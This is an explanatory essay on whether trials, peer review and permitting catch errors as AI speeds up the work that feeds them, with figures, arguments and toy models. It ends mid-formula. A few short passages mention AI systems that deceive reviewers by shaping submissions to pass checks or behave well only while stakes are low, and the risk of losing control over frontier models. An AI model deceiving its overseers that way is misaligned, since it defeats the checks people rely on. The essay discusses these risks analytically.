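# Do slow approval processes catch the errors of fast AI? Trials, permits and peer review as safeguards

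## What approval pipelines check, and where the time goes

An approval pipeline is the sequence of checks that a product, a claim or a project must pass before anyone may use, publish or build it. A new medicine must go through laboratory tests, trials in people and a regulator's review. A scientific paper has to satisfy an editor and a few expert reviewers. A power line or a reactor needs permits, and in the United States the agency that grants them usually has to study the environmental effects first.

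AI has sped up the work that comes before these checks. A model can propose a candidate drug, write a paper or draft an environmental review in days. Approval still takes months for the paper, years for the drug and often years for the project. AI is already in practical use in drug development, according to IQVIA (2026), a health data company that also runs trials. Yet clinical development as a whole took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to IQVIA figures reported in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Parker, Canter and colleagues (2026) write in *From Research to Care* that AI helps biologists find promising treatments faster, but the American system for testing them in people has not kept up.

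Whether that is a problem or a protection depends on whether the slow steps catch errors and attempts to deceive and, if they do, which part of the delay is responsible.

### A drug

The American process closely resembles those of other rich countries. A company first tests the compound in the laboratory and in animals. This stage takes 31 months on average and testing in people takes about 95, according to figures that the US health department (HHS) cites in its work on trial costs. Before the first human dose, the company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plan. FDA reviewers have 30 days to look for unreasonable risk to the volunteers, and they can stop the trial from starting.

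Trials then come in phases. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, phase 1 usually lasts several months and involves 20 to 100 people. Researchers want to know how much of the drug the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and up to two years. It is too small to show whether the drug helps, so researchers use it to gather more safety data and plan the next trial. Phase 3, in which the company must show a benefit, enrols 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. About 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% past phase 2 and 25 to 30% past phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

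The company then files a marketing application with every study it has run. *Step 4* of FDA's companion guide gives the review team 6 to 10 months to decide. A medical officer and a statistician examine the clinical data, a pharmacologist examines the animal data, and a supervisor in each discipline reviews their work. Inspectors visit the hospitals that ran the trials. After approval, checking continues more loosely, through reports of side effects and sometimes phase 4 trials with several thousand patients.

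### A paper

An editor reads a submission first and rejects many without consulting anyone. In medicine, these rejections take about 11 days on average, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). If the paper passes, the editor invites experts in the field, waits for enough of them to accept, waits again for their reports, and decides. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (2026), a simulation study, uses an average of 13 weeks from submission to that first decision, a figure taken from a 2017 study by Huisman and Smits. Authors then revise, often more than once. At *Proceedings B*, a biology journal, submission to online publication takes an average of 217 days, according to the Royal Society's *Publishing times*. Research presented at the Peer Review Congress found a range of 5.6 to 11.9 months among health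 policy journals.

Reviewers read the manuscript and ask whether the methods could support the conclusion, whether the statistics fit the data, and whether the authors know the earlier work. They seldom see the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment, and nobody visits the laboratory. Readers therefore do much of the checking after publication. When they find a fault, the editor can publish a correction or, if the findings are unreliable, retract the paper.

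### A permit

A developer who wants to build a mine, a transmission line or a reactor applies to the agencies with authority over the land, the water or the technology. Engineers at those agencies do a technical review. For a reactor, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff examine the design, the site and the emergency plans.

An environmental review runs alongside this process. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, including whether to grant a permit, but doesn't require them to pick the least harmful option. Types of projects that rarely do damage get a categorical exclusion, a short form of clearance. Less certain cases need an environmental assessment, and projects with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for an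 assessment and two for a statement, with room for extensions. It also let applicants draft these documents themselves under the agency's supervision, which is where an AI-written draft would most naturally enter the process.

Neighbours, tribes, other agencies and campaign groups can comment, and the agency answers the substantial points before it decides. Opponents can then sue. The judge checks whether the agency followed the law and had a reasoned basis for its decision, but does not redo the science. If the agency failed on either count, the judge can send the permit back.

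### What a check can get wrong

An approval process makes a *false approval* when it lets through something harmful, useless or untrue, and a *false rejection* when it blocks or delays something sound. False rejections are harder to see, because nobody records which patients a drug would have saved if it had come three years sooner.

The *detection rate* is the share of seriously flawed items that a check catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions are seriously flawed and reviewers stop 30 of the 50. The detection rate is 60%, and there are 20 false approvals. In general, if a share *q* of *N* submissions is flawed and the detection rate is *d*, then

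false approvals = *N* × *q* × (1 − *d*).

AI is increasing the number of submissions, so false approvals rise even if reviewers work as well as before. A high rejection rate doesn't show that reviewers are accurate, because a journal that rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100% while also rejecting every good paper. Drug trials stop more than nine in ten candidates, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many bad drugs got through or how many good ones the trials stopped.

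An honest error in a submission is a mistake that wasn't made to get past the check. Richard Graham, who has worked in drug development for nearly 30 years, gave mislabelled, lost or unusable biological samples as ordinary examples in Healthcare Brew's *Experts are cautiously excited about ‘real-time’ FDA clinical trials*. *Deception* is a false or misleading submission made in order to pass, and FDA inspectors look for it when they check whether anyone has fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The difference matters because a deceiver can study the check and shape the submission around it, for example by fabricating data with just the pattern that a statistician expects. This definition of deception depends on the falsehood's purpose, so it can cover an AI system's output without first settling whether the system has intentions in the human sense.

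### Observation, examination and waiting

The months in a pipeline are made up of three kinds of time. *Observation time* is how long it takes for an outcome to occur and for someone to see it. *Examination time* is the hours that reviewers or inspectors spend checking the work. *Waiting time* is taken up by queues, paperwork and contract negotiation, during which nobody checks anything.

| | Drug | Paper | Permit |
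|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Following phase 3 patients until a fracture or a late side effect would show | Growing cells for an extra experiment that a reviewer wants | Counting nesting birds on the site through a breeding season |
| Examination | An FDA statistician going through the trial data | A reviewer testing the methods against the conclusion | An agency hydrologist checking a groundwater model |
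| Waiting | A hospital and a company negotiating the trial contract | An editor hoping for replies from people who then decline | A complete application lying in a queue for a case officer |

More staff or better software can shorten examination, and might remove much of the waiting without reducing safety. Observation is harder to shorten. Adding patients helps detect rare harms. A trial needs about 3,000 patients on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. But a harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

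A long process is not necessarily thorough. Peer review is the clearest example, because people have measured how long its parts take. The survey in *Scientific sinkhole* found that reviewers spend a median of four hours on a first review and two on a re-review. Three reviewers would spend twelve hours on first reviews, or a day and a half of work, in the 13 weeks that an author waits for a first decision. Twelve hours is a little low, because it leaves out some of the thinking that editors and careful reviewers do, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to account for much of the wait.

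Much of the rest of the time goes to finding reviewers. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review, nearly double the 2018 rate, according to Silverchair, a publishing technology company. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), which argues for replacing journals with an open archive, also counts production queues and sequential revision rounds as overhead. Including revision goes a bit far, since authors also use those rounds to fix the problems reviewers found.

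### The FDA's estimate of dead time

On 28 April 2026, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, told reporters that on average 45% of the time between a phase 1 trial and the application to the FDA is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. He meant periods when no trial is running. According to the trade outlet Xtalks, he said the share had grown from 25% to 35% and then to 45%. He was speaking at the launch of two cancer trials that send agreed safety and efficacy results to the FDA as they come in.

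Makary's figure of 45% looks high beside published measurements. Roland (2025), in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, put the gaps between trials at 17 months of a 9.3-year programme in 2024, or about 15%. That programme length runs to approval, and excluding a year for the FDA's review raises the share to 17%. Even with the 32-month gaps of 2022, the pandemic peak, the same calculation gives less than 30%. Makary's definition also includes the months between the last trial and the application, but for the 2024 share to reach 45%, companies would have to spend more than two years, on average, assembling the application, which seems too long. The FDA press release of the same day describes a "hiatus" between phases but gives no figure for it.

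Makary has better support on the direction of change. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021) reports a Tufts University group's findings on drugs approved between 2008 and 2018 without an expedited review. Of these programmes, 82% had a gap between phases 2 and 3, and the average gap grew from 12 months in the first half of the period to 21.6 months in the second. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew again in 2025, by three months.

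More importantly, people may still be checking the last trial when no trial is running, so dead time in Makary's sense is not the same as waiting time. Tobolowsky and Valentine, lawyers who take companies through FDA review, make this objection in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* (2026). They have often seen raw data mislead people about a trial because someone recorded it wrongly or some other event had affected the patients. They consider time spent cleaning the data and arguing over it with FDA scientists well spent. They have a commercial interest in those meetings, but their point holds regardless. The executives whom the Tufts group interviewed gave a mixed list of causes: exchanges with regulators, poor inputs to decisions, drug supplies that nobody had planned for, and trouble reaching agreement inside the company. The exchanges with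 regulators are at least partly examination, but the other causes mostly are not.

The 45% leaves out some of the waiting. Enrolling patients took 15.9 months in 2024, by Roland's count, and a trial that is short of volunteers still counts as running. More delay comes before phase 1 begins. According to HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan for winning early trials back from China and Australia, ethics approval and contract negotiation in the US can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols, and companies often wait up to 60 days for a preliminary meeting with the FDA. Some of those 13 months are spent on examination, since an ethics board has to read the protocol.

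So the 45% is best read as one official's rough estimate of the share of time when no trial is running, not as a measure of how much time the FDA could cut without losing a check. Current reforms aim to change more than the waiting. At the April launch, Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, asked, "Can we make a decision off of less information?" In September 2026 the health department started a programme to redesign trials, and its manager saw no reason it could not cut the timeline by half or more, according to *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026). The programme seeks automation, which would mostly cut waiting, but also trials with fewer patients and no separate phases, which would change how much researchers observe.

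### Approval on a surrogate

American law already allows trials to shorten observation time by using a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, tumour shrinkage can stand in for longer life, and bone density for fewer fractures. Surrogates usually change sooner than the outcomes do, so a trial that relies on one can finish earlier.

The FDA sometimes accepts a well-established surrogate for ordinary approval, while *accelerated approval* allows a less certain one. The FDA created this route by regulation in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, and Congress later wrote it into section 506(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and generally offer an advantage over existing treatments. The company must show an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict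 clinical benefit", or on some early clinical result with the same predictive value. It must also run a *confirmatory trial*, which tests whether the drug helps patients. Since the end of 2022 the FDA has been able to require this trial to be under way before approval. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual, and some drugs have lost their approval.

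The lung cancer drug osimertinib took this route. It entered human testing in March 2013, won accelerated approval in November 2015 because it shrank tumours, and received full approval in March 2017. In the sixteen months between the two approvals, doctors prescribed it while part of the observation was still going on. Priority review, another FDA programme that people often confuse with accelerated approval, cuts the agency's own review from ten months to six but does not shorten the trials.

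## The arguments for speeding up, keeping or redesigning the checks

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that some of the delay is useless. They disagree about how much of the rest regulators can cut as AI speeds up the work before approval, and about who should have to prove that a step is safe to drop.

### The case for speed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Dario Amodei argues that the FDA and its European counterpart require many stages of testing because of pessimistic assumptions: that a drug candidate often doesn't work, and that even if it does, it often has serious safety problems. He blames those assumptions for part of the delay. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that offers drug researchers its models, so he stands to gain if AI-designed drugs reach patients sooner.

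He expects AI to send regulators many more drug candidates, some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully and some in new classes of therapy. He also expects the drugs to have larger effects and fewer safety problems. He writes that without reform, AI "will simply jam or overload this system".

His prediction about the quality of new drug candidates matters more to his case than his prediction about their number. If the new candidates were as unreliable as today's, it would make sense to hire more reviewers and keep the tests. But if most of them work, regulators will be treating them with a suspicion that made sense when most candidates failed. Trials would then shrink somewhat even without reform, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many.

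For the rest, Amodei names six areas where AI simulation or analysis might take over from slow and expensive experiments:

| AI method | What it could replace or reduce |
|---|---|
| Modelling how the body processes a drug and how the drug acts on the body | Some measurements in animals and volunteers |
| Predicting toxicity | Animal tests in several species |
| Choosing doses more accurately | Trials that cover a wide range of doses |
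| Validating biomarkers (measurable signs of disease or of response to treatment) in large datasets | New studies to validate each marker |
| Synthetic control arms, which use existing or simulated patient data | Some of the patients recruited for comparison |
| Developing surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and neurodegeneration | Years of follow-up |

Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept these methods, so that they can adopt each one as soon as it works. He also wants "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval" for treatments that turn out to work very well with little warning. He says he doesn't want snake-oil drugs to proliferate.

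Amodei's remedies don't quite fit the problem he describes. If drugs backed up at the FDA, the agency would be short of time to examine them, and none of the methods in the table would add reviewers. They would mostly make trials and animal studies smaller or shorter, which reduces observation. Trials may still be the right place to save time. According to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), the FDA's own review has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, while the average length of clinical trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018. With a surge of drug candidates, hospitals and trial volunteers would probably run short before reviewers did. But trials also reveal a drug's faults in patients, so cutting them back, as Amodei proposes, is riskier than cutting paperwork.

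### The patients nobody counts

The case for speed draws on an older argument about what officials get blamed for. In *Free to Choose* (1980), the economists Milton and Rose Friedman asked readers to imagine being an FDA official deciding on a new drug. An official who approves another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, will be named in every newspaper, but hardly anyone will know if the official turns down a drug that would have saved many lives. The people it would have saved can't complain, because neither they nor their families know it could have helped. The Friedmans concluded that even a well-meaning official will reject or postpone many good drugs.

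This explains why officials might lean towards delay, but not how far they lean. It also fits some diseases better than others. During the AIDS epidemic, patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and campaigned loudly for them. Someone who will have a stroke in three years doesn't know that a delayed drug would have prevented it.

The loss from slow approval is hard to count. *Uneven Frontiers*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology, reports that the number of drug candidates discovered has roughly doubled over the past decade while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. The firm describes the resulting loss as treatments that never reach patients. That overstates the loss, because most candidates fail in trials and many recent ones haven't had time to finish them. A better method would estimate how many lives each approved drug would have saved if it had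 come sooner. But those estimates rely on hindsight. Before the trials, nobody knew which candidates were good, and releasing them all early would have exposed patients to the bad ones too.

### A gate for AI models

In the same essay, Amodei asks for a new approval step for the most powerful AI models. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would have to submit any model above a set computing-power threshold to an independent tester. The tester would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the model's release. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration handles aircraft.

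He treats the two cases differently because he thinks they will go wrong in different ways. AI models bring new dangers that emerge quickly, and nobody has experience of handling them. In medicine, he expects an old system to receive more products than it can handle, and these may well be safer than those the system was designed for. So he worries more about losing the benefits of new drugs than about missing their risks.

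Inexperience is also a reason to doubt that the gate would work. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, defines FDA-style approval in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. It suits drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, and because reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to estimate the odds. It suits frontier AI less well because the product is hard to define, many people might build models without anyone noticing, and nobody can list the possible harms and put probabilities on them.

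Carpenter was writing two years before Amodei, whose computing threshold and short list of risks partly define what the regulator would look at. But Amodei admits part of the problem in a footnote about Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, a company can easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

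Other critics object to requiring approval at all. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, calls such a requirement "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He thinks it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He also accuses Amodei of seeking *regulatory capture* by frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had predicted that accusation when the essay came out. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

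Juan Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, adds that officials could use a veto to punish companies they dislike. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes FDA-style approval for AI. Yet he acknowledges that the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and that companies get due process and some predictability. He considers the White House's informal vetting of AI models in 2026 worse, because outsiders don't know what standard a model has to meet.

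Sacks complains that good AI models will sit in a queue, and Amodei makes much the same complaint about drugs. In both cases, the better the testing, the weaker the complaint, because the wait is useful if testers find dangerous products.

### The case for keeping the slow steps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the slow steps will probably stay and that many of them should. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Benefits and harms mostly come when people use the products, and better methods don't automatically speed up adoption.

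AI adoption is especially slow in fields where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They give safety as a major reason, since it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used.

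Their main example is a tool made by Epic, a medical records company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input predicts the diagnosis very well in old records, but it isn't available yet when a hospital needs the warning.

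Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to new knowledge about people, and they specifically mention drug testing. The game-playing program AlphaZero could learn in hours because it could play against itself, and losing a game harms nobody. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of road testing. Safety limits experiments on patients in the same way. The two researchers don't think societies should let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly.

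Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, argues more generally that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". A better version of an AI system will remove limits that come only from a lack of ability, but licences, compulsory trials and doctors' liability for malpractice will remain. For example, a model might design an excellent drug molecule but couldn't certify it.

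This is a good argument for having checks that the developer doesn't control, but a weaker defence of the time they take. Epic's tool failed after hospitals had started using it, so the case shows the value of testing in real conditions, but not that a slow approval step caught the fault. The history of electricity is also awkward evidence for the safety argument, because slow adoption can have causes that protect nobody. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, mainly because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

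Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They say that concerns about "runaway bureaucracy" in the regulation of high-risk AI are credible, and that society will have to reform "sclerotic institutions" to get the benefits of AI. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. They disagree mostly with Amodei's premise that AI will make many tests unnecessary, a change he wants agencies to prepare for. They expect the need for real-world testing to last, and see no reason to assume that a more capable model will remove it.

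### The case for redesign

Other writers would speed up approval in some cases and keep it just as demanding in others. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, argue that whenever the FDA demands a major piece of evidence, it should say what uncertainty the evidence is meant to resolve. They would have the agency accept a validated model, laboratory data or a small targeted study where that can resolve it, and require a randomised trial in patients where nothing else can.

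They illustrate the rule with two drugs. The first is a biosimilar, a near copy of a biological medicine in use. Laboratory instruments can compare the copy with the original in great detail, so a further trial of whether it works may add almost nothing. The second, at the other extreme, is a new Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has validated in people. Even a convincing computer model can't establish whether changing that target changes the disease, so the company needs a real trial. Niazi has long argued for dropping some biosimilar trials, and he works in the industry that would save money by dropping them, but the FDA has increasingly agreed with him.

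Epstein and Niazi also call for safeguards. They would require companies to test their models against real patient outcomes, since agreement with another model proves little. Reviewers would be able to see the training data, the assumptions and the ways the models fail, and monitoring would continue after approval.

This rule is better than asking whether regulators are too strict in general. Under it, the agency would accept each method in Amodei's table separately, for the question it can be used to answer. But somebody has to list the uncertainties in advance, and a trial in thousands of people also catches problems that nobody thought to list. The list is fairly complete for an ordinary pill, as Carpenter says of drugs generally. It would be least complete for the entirely new forms of therapy that Amodei expects AI to create, so the agency would need to be most careful with those.

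Amodei speculated in a podcast interview that trials might soon take a year because AI would design better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project to make trials easier to run, responded in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She agrees that trials are too slow but doubts that better drugs will make them faster.

She thought he was confusing a trial's *chance of success* with its *speed*. The chance of success depends on the drug, and most AI work in biology aims to raise it. Speed, meaning how long the trial takes to produce data once it has begun, depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators, shipping samples and waiting for the body to respond. Confidence in the drug changes little of this. Osteoporosis drugs, for instance, do unusually well in late trials but still need years of follow-up before enough patients break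 a bone.

Teslo distinguishes *validation* from *learning* to answer the argument that trials would become a formality, and their length would matter little, if AI designed drugs that almost always worked. Large phase 3 trials mainly validate, by confirming that a treatment works under set conditions. Small early trials mainly teach researchers how the drug behaves in people and how the disease reacts. Most AI systems for drug development have trained on data from cells and animals, which resemble patients imperfectly. They will need far more human data, which has to come from trials, before anyone can treat their predictions as nearly certain. A regulator who waived early trials because a model gave a drug a high chance of success would therefore lose data that could improve the next model.

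Teslo also extends the Friedmans' argument to drugs that nobody tries to develop. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. The researchers attributed the difference in investment to the shorter trials, which leave a company more years of patent protection. They estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner would raise research spending by 7 to 23%. Blood cancers may also attract investors for other reasons, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. Neither AI nor a faster FDA review would remove the disincentive to invest where trials stay long.

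She therefore wants better surrogate endpoints and trials that are easier to run. For most early trials of conventional drugs, she would let an ethics committee approve the study and have the company merely notify the regulator, as in Australia. The FDA would keep its power to inspect and stop trials.

### What the disagreement turns on

A short calculation helps to sort out these positions. Take one stage of checking that adds *t* months to approval, with *q* again the flawed share and *d* the detection rate, counting only flawed candidates that no other stage would catch. A flawed product does harm *H*, on average, before somebody withdraws it. A sound product would have done good worth *B* in each month of the delay. The stage is worth keeping if

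*q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B* × *t*.

The Friedmans complain that officials look only at the left-hand side of the formula. Teslo adds a benefit to that side that the formula omits, because what people learn from a trial can also improve the next drug.

None of these writers measures *d* or identifies which part of the delay produces it. Most of the methods in Amodei's table would cut observation. Teslo's reforms are aimed more at waiting and duplicate review, although better surrogates would cut observation too. If trials catch bad drugs mainly because time passes and patients get worse, Amodei's changes are dangerous, while much of what Teslo wants would reduce safety only a little. If trials catch them mainly when a statistician goes through the data, regulators could shorten follow-up with less risk, but would need many more statisticians to handle the volume.

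Later correction affects *H*. A regulator can change a drug's label or withdraw the drug after an early approval, but this protects patients only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the drug. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually connect a crash to a faulty vehicle, with social media, where researchers still argue about what the product caused. Doctors will quickly notice a drug that causes a rare and striking liver failure, but they may miss one that slightly increases the number of heart attacks among elderly patients, who have many anyway.

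AI's effect on *q*, the share of candidates that are flawed, could change the answer more than anything else. When nine candidates in ten are flawed, *q* is nine times 1 − *q*. If AI lowered *q* to one half, the two would be equal, and a stage would have to prevent nine times as much harm per flawed drug to justify the same delay. But there is little evidence yet that AI has done this. OpenAI reports that companies built around AI, together with their partners, had brought 75 molecules into human trials by late 2023 and that 67 were still in trials. By mid-2025 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had got through phase 3. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, notes that success in discovery has yet to produce an approved medicine. Phase 2 and phase 3 trials would show whether these drugs work better than others, but too few of those trials have finished.

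Deception could make *d* much lower than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deceptive AI as an engineering problem. They expect organisations to require that a system prove reliable on less important work first, and they would rely on several layers of defence in case it behaves well only while the stakes are low. Carpenter sees repeated dealings with the regulator as a deterrent for companies. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, so a firm that expects to need many more approvals has more reason to behave well with the regulator than a start-up with a single drug.

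Replacing patients with simulations would also give a dishonest company a new way to mislead reviewers. In an ordinary trial, inspectors can check the company's submission against hospital records. With a synthetic control arm, the company could construct dozens of comparison groups and submit the one that makes its drug look best. Showing reviewers the model's data and assumptions, as Epstein and Niazi propose, would help, but reviewers would also need to know about the comparisons the company left out.

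## What models predict about delay and detection

A check's detection rate depends on how many hours reviewers have, how much evidence a trial produces and how many people try the product. Simple models can show how strongly each factor matters and whether delay alone improves detection. The three illustrations use round numbers rather than measured ones.

### Illustration 1: fixed reviewer hours

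Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them seriously flawed. Its reviewers have 10,000 hours between them, or 10 hours per paper, which is close to the twelve that three real reviewers spend on first reviews. Suppose also that as long as a flaw remains unfound, each further hour has the same chance of turning it up. After *h* hours the detection rate is then

*d* = 1 − e^(−*h*/10).

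In the model, reviewers given ten hours catch 63% of the 100 flawed papers, so about 37 pass. If they never reject sound work, the journal accepts 937 papers, of which 3.9% are flawed. Only experiments with planted errors can show whether real reviewers do as well.

If AI multiplies submissions by ten while the reviewers' total hours stay the same, each paper gets one hour, the detection rate drops to 9.5%, and about 905 flawed papers pass. They make up 9.1% of the papers the journal accepts, only slightly less than the 10% it would have if it accepted every submission without review.

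| | Papers | Hours per paper | Detection rate | Flawed papers accepted | Flawed share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 63% | 37 | 3.9% |
| Ten times the volume | 10,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 905 | 9.1% |
| Ten times the volume, half the flaw rate | 10,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 452 | 4.5% |

In the last row, AI also halves the flaw rate. A randomly chosen accepted paper is then only slightly more likely to be flawed than at the start, but there are twelve times as many flawed papers to find and retract. The journal also publishes 9,500 sound papers, up from 900. To keep the number of flawed papers at 37, either AI would have to cut the flaw rate from 10% to about 0.4% with no extra reviewing, or reviewers would have to spend 33 hours on each paper, 330,000 hours in all, with no drop in the flaw rate.

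If papers waited a year instead of a month, these figures would not change, and the same 905 flawed papers would get through. Requiring ten hours of review per paper would protect readers, but the journal could then review only 1,000 of the 10,000 papers each year, and the rest would join a queue that never clears.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 230,322 submissions to the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. If submissions to the imaginary journal grew by that much and reviewer hours stayed the same, 58 flawed papers would pass, or 4.8% of those accepted. At that pace, submissions would take nearly ten years to grow tenfold, as in the second row of the table.

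The calculation overstates how well journals keep out flawed papers, because it treats a rejection as final. An author can send the same paper elsewhere. If five journals in turn each have a 63% chance of catching the flaw, and the author never fixes it, the paper has a 90% chance of getting into one of them.

Waiting can still affect what authors choose to submit. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) treats the wait as part of the price of a review, with any fee making up the rest. A queue might therefore protect a journal by deterring people who expect a rejection. Once papers are easy to produce, though, it probably deters careful authors more than mass submitters. An author with one good paper loses a year, while someone with a hundred machine-written papers can send each to a different journal and wait for them all at once.

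### Illustration 2: prior odds

A trial's *power* is the chance that it succeeds if the drug works, and its *false-positive rate* is the chance that it succeeds if the drug doesn't. Ordinary values are 80% for power and 2.5% for the false-positive rate. If 1,000 candidates go through such trials and 10% of them work, 80 of the 100 good drugs succeed, and so do 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones. A positive result is then right 78% of the time, compared with 97% if half the candidates work.

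The *prior* is the share of candidates entering the trial that work. A positive result multiplies the prior odds by the trial's power divided by its false-positive rate, here 0.80/0.025 = 32. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become 32 to 9, and even odds become 32 to 1.

Amodei's argument is arithmetically correct. If AI raises the share of drug candidates that work, a positive result from the same trial becomes more convincing, and a regulator could accept a weaker trial. But the regulator will approve too many useless drugs if companies overstate that share. Suppose it wants 90% of its approvals to be right, and companies persuade it that half their candidates work. It could then let the false-positive rate rise to 8.9%, and each trial would need about 39% fewer patients. If only one candidate in ten works, however, the regulator would approve about 80 good drugs and 80 useless ones out of every 1,000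 candidates, so half of its approvals would be wrong.

The regulator could discover this by counting how many trials succeed, which should be 44% with a prior of one half but only 16% with a prior of one in ten. But that takes many finished trials, and by then patients would be taking the useless drugs.

A second successful trial multiplies the odds by 32 again, so the result is then right more than 99% of the time, whichever prior is true. An inflated prior therefore does the most damage when there is the least trial evidence, which is also when a company has the most reason to rely on one.

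This matters now because regulators are starting to allow priors in the analysis itself. A *Bayesian* trial combines its own data with a prior, which can come from past studies, and reports the probability that the treatment works. The FDA published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical devices in 2010 but held off on doing the same for drugs until recently, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The FDA's draft guidance for drugs now covers the use of these methods in the main analysis of whether a drug is safe and effective.

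### Should the threshold depend on the disease?

Drug trials are usually held to a 2.5% false-positive rate, whether the illness is mild or fatal. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best rate if regulators weighed the harm to patients from approving an ineffective drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which has no good treatment, the best rate was 23.9% to 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard.

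An earlier version of the analysis, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives the formula. Let *N* be the number of people with the disease, *n* the number of patients in each arm of the trial, α the false-positive rate and β the chance of missing a drug that works. Expected harm is

½ (*N* *c*₁ α + *n* *c*₁) + ½ (*N* *c*₂ β + *n* γ *N* *c*₂).

The first bracket is for a useless drug. It counts side effects (*c*₁ per person) in patients who took the drug during the trial and in everyone who takes it after a false approval. The second bracket is for a drug that works. It counts the burden of the disease (*c*₂ per person) if the regulator rejects the drug, plus a small delay penalty, γ, for each patient added to the trial, because recruiting them delays the drug for everybody. The two economists took *c*₁ and *c*₂ from American figures on death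 and disability. On a scale where 1 is death, side effects scored 0.07, prostate cancer 0.05 and pancreatic cancer 0.71. The economists then searched for the *n* and α that make the total smallest.

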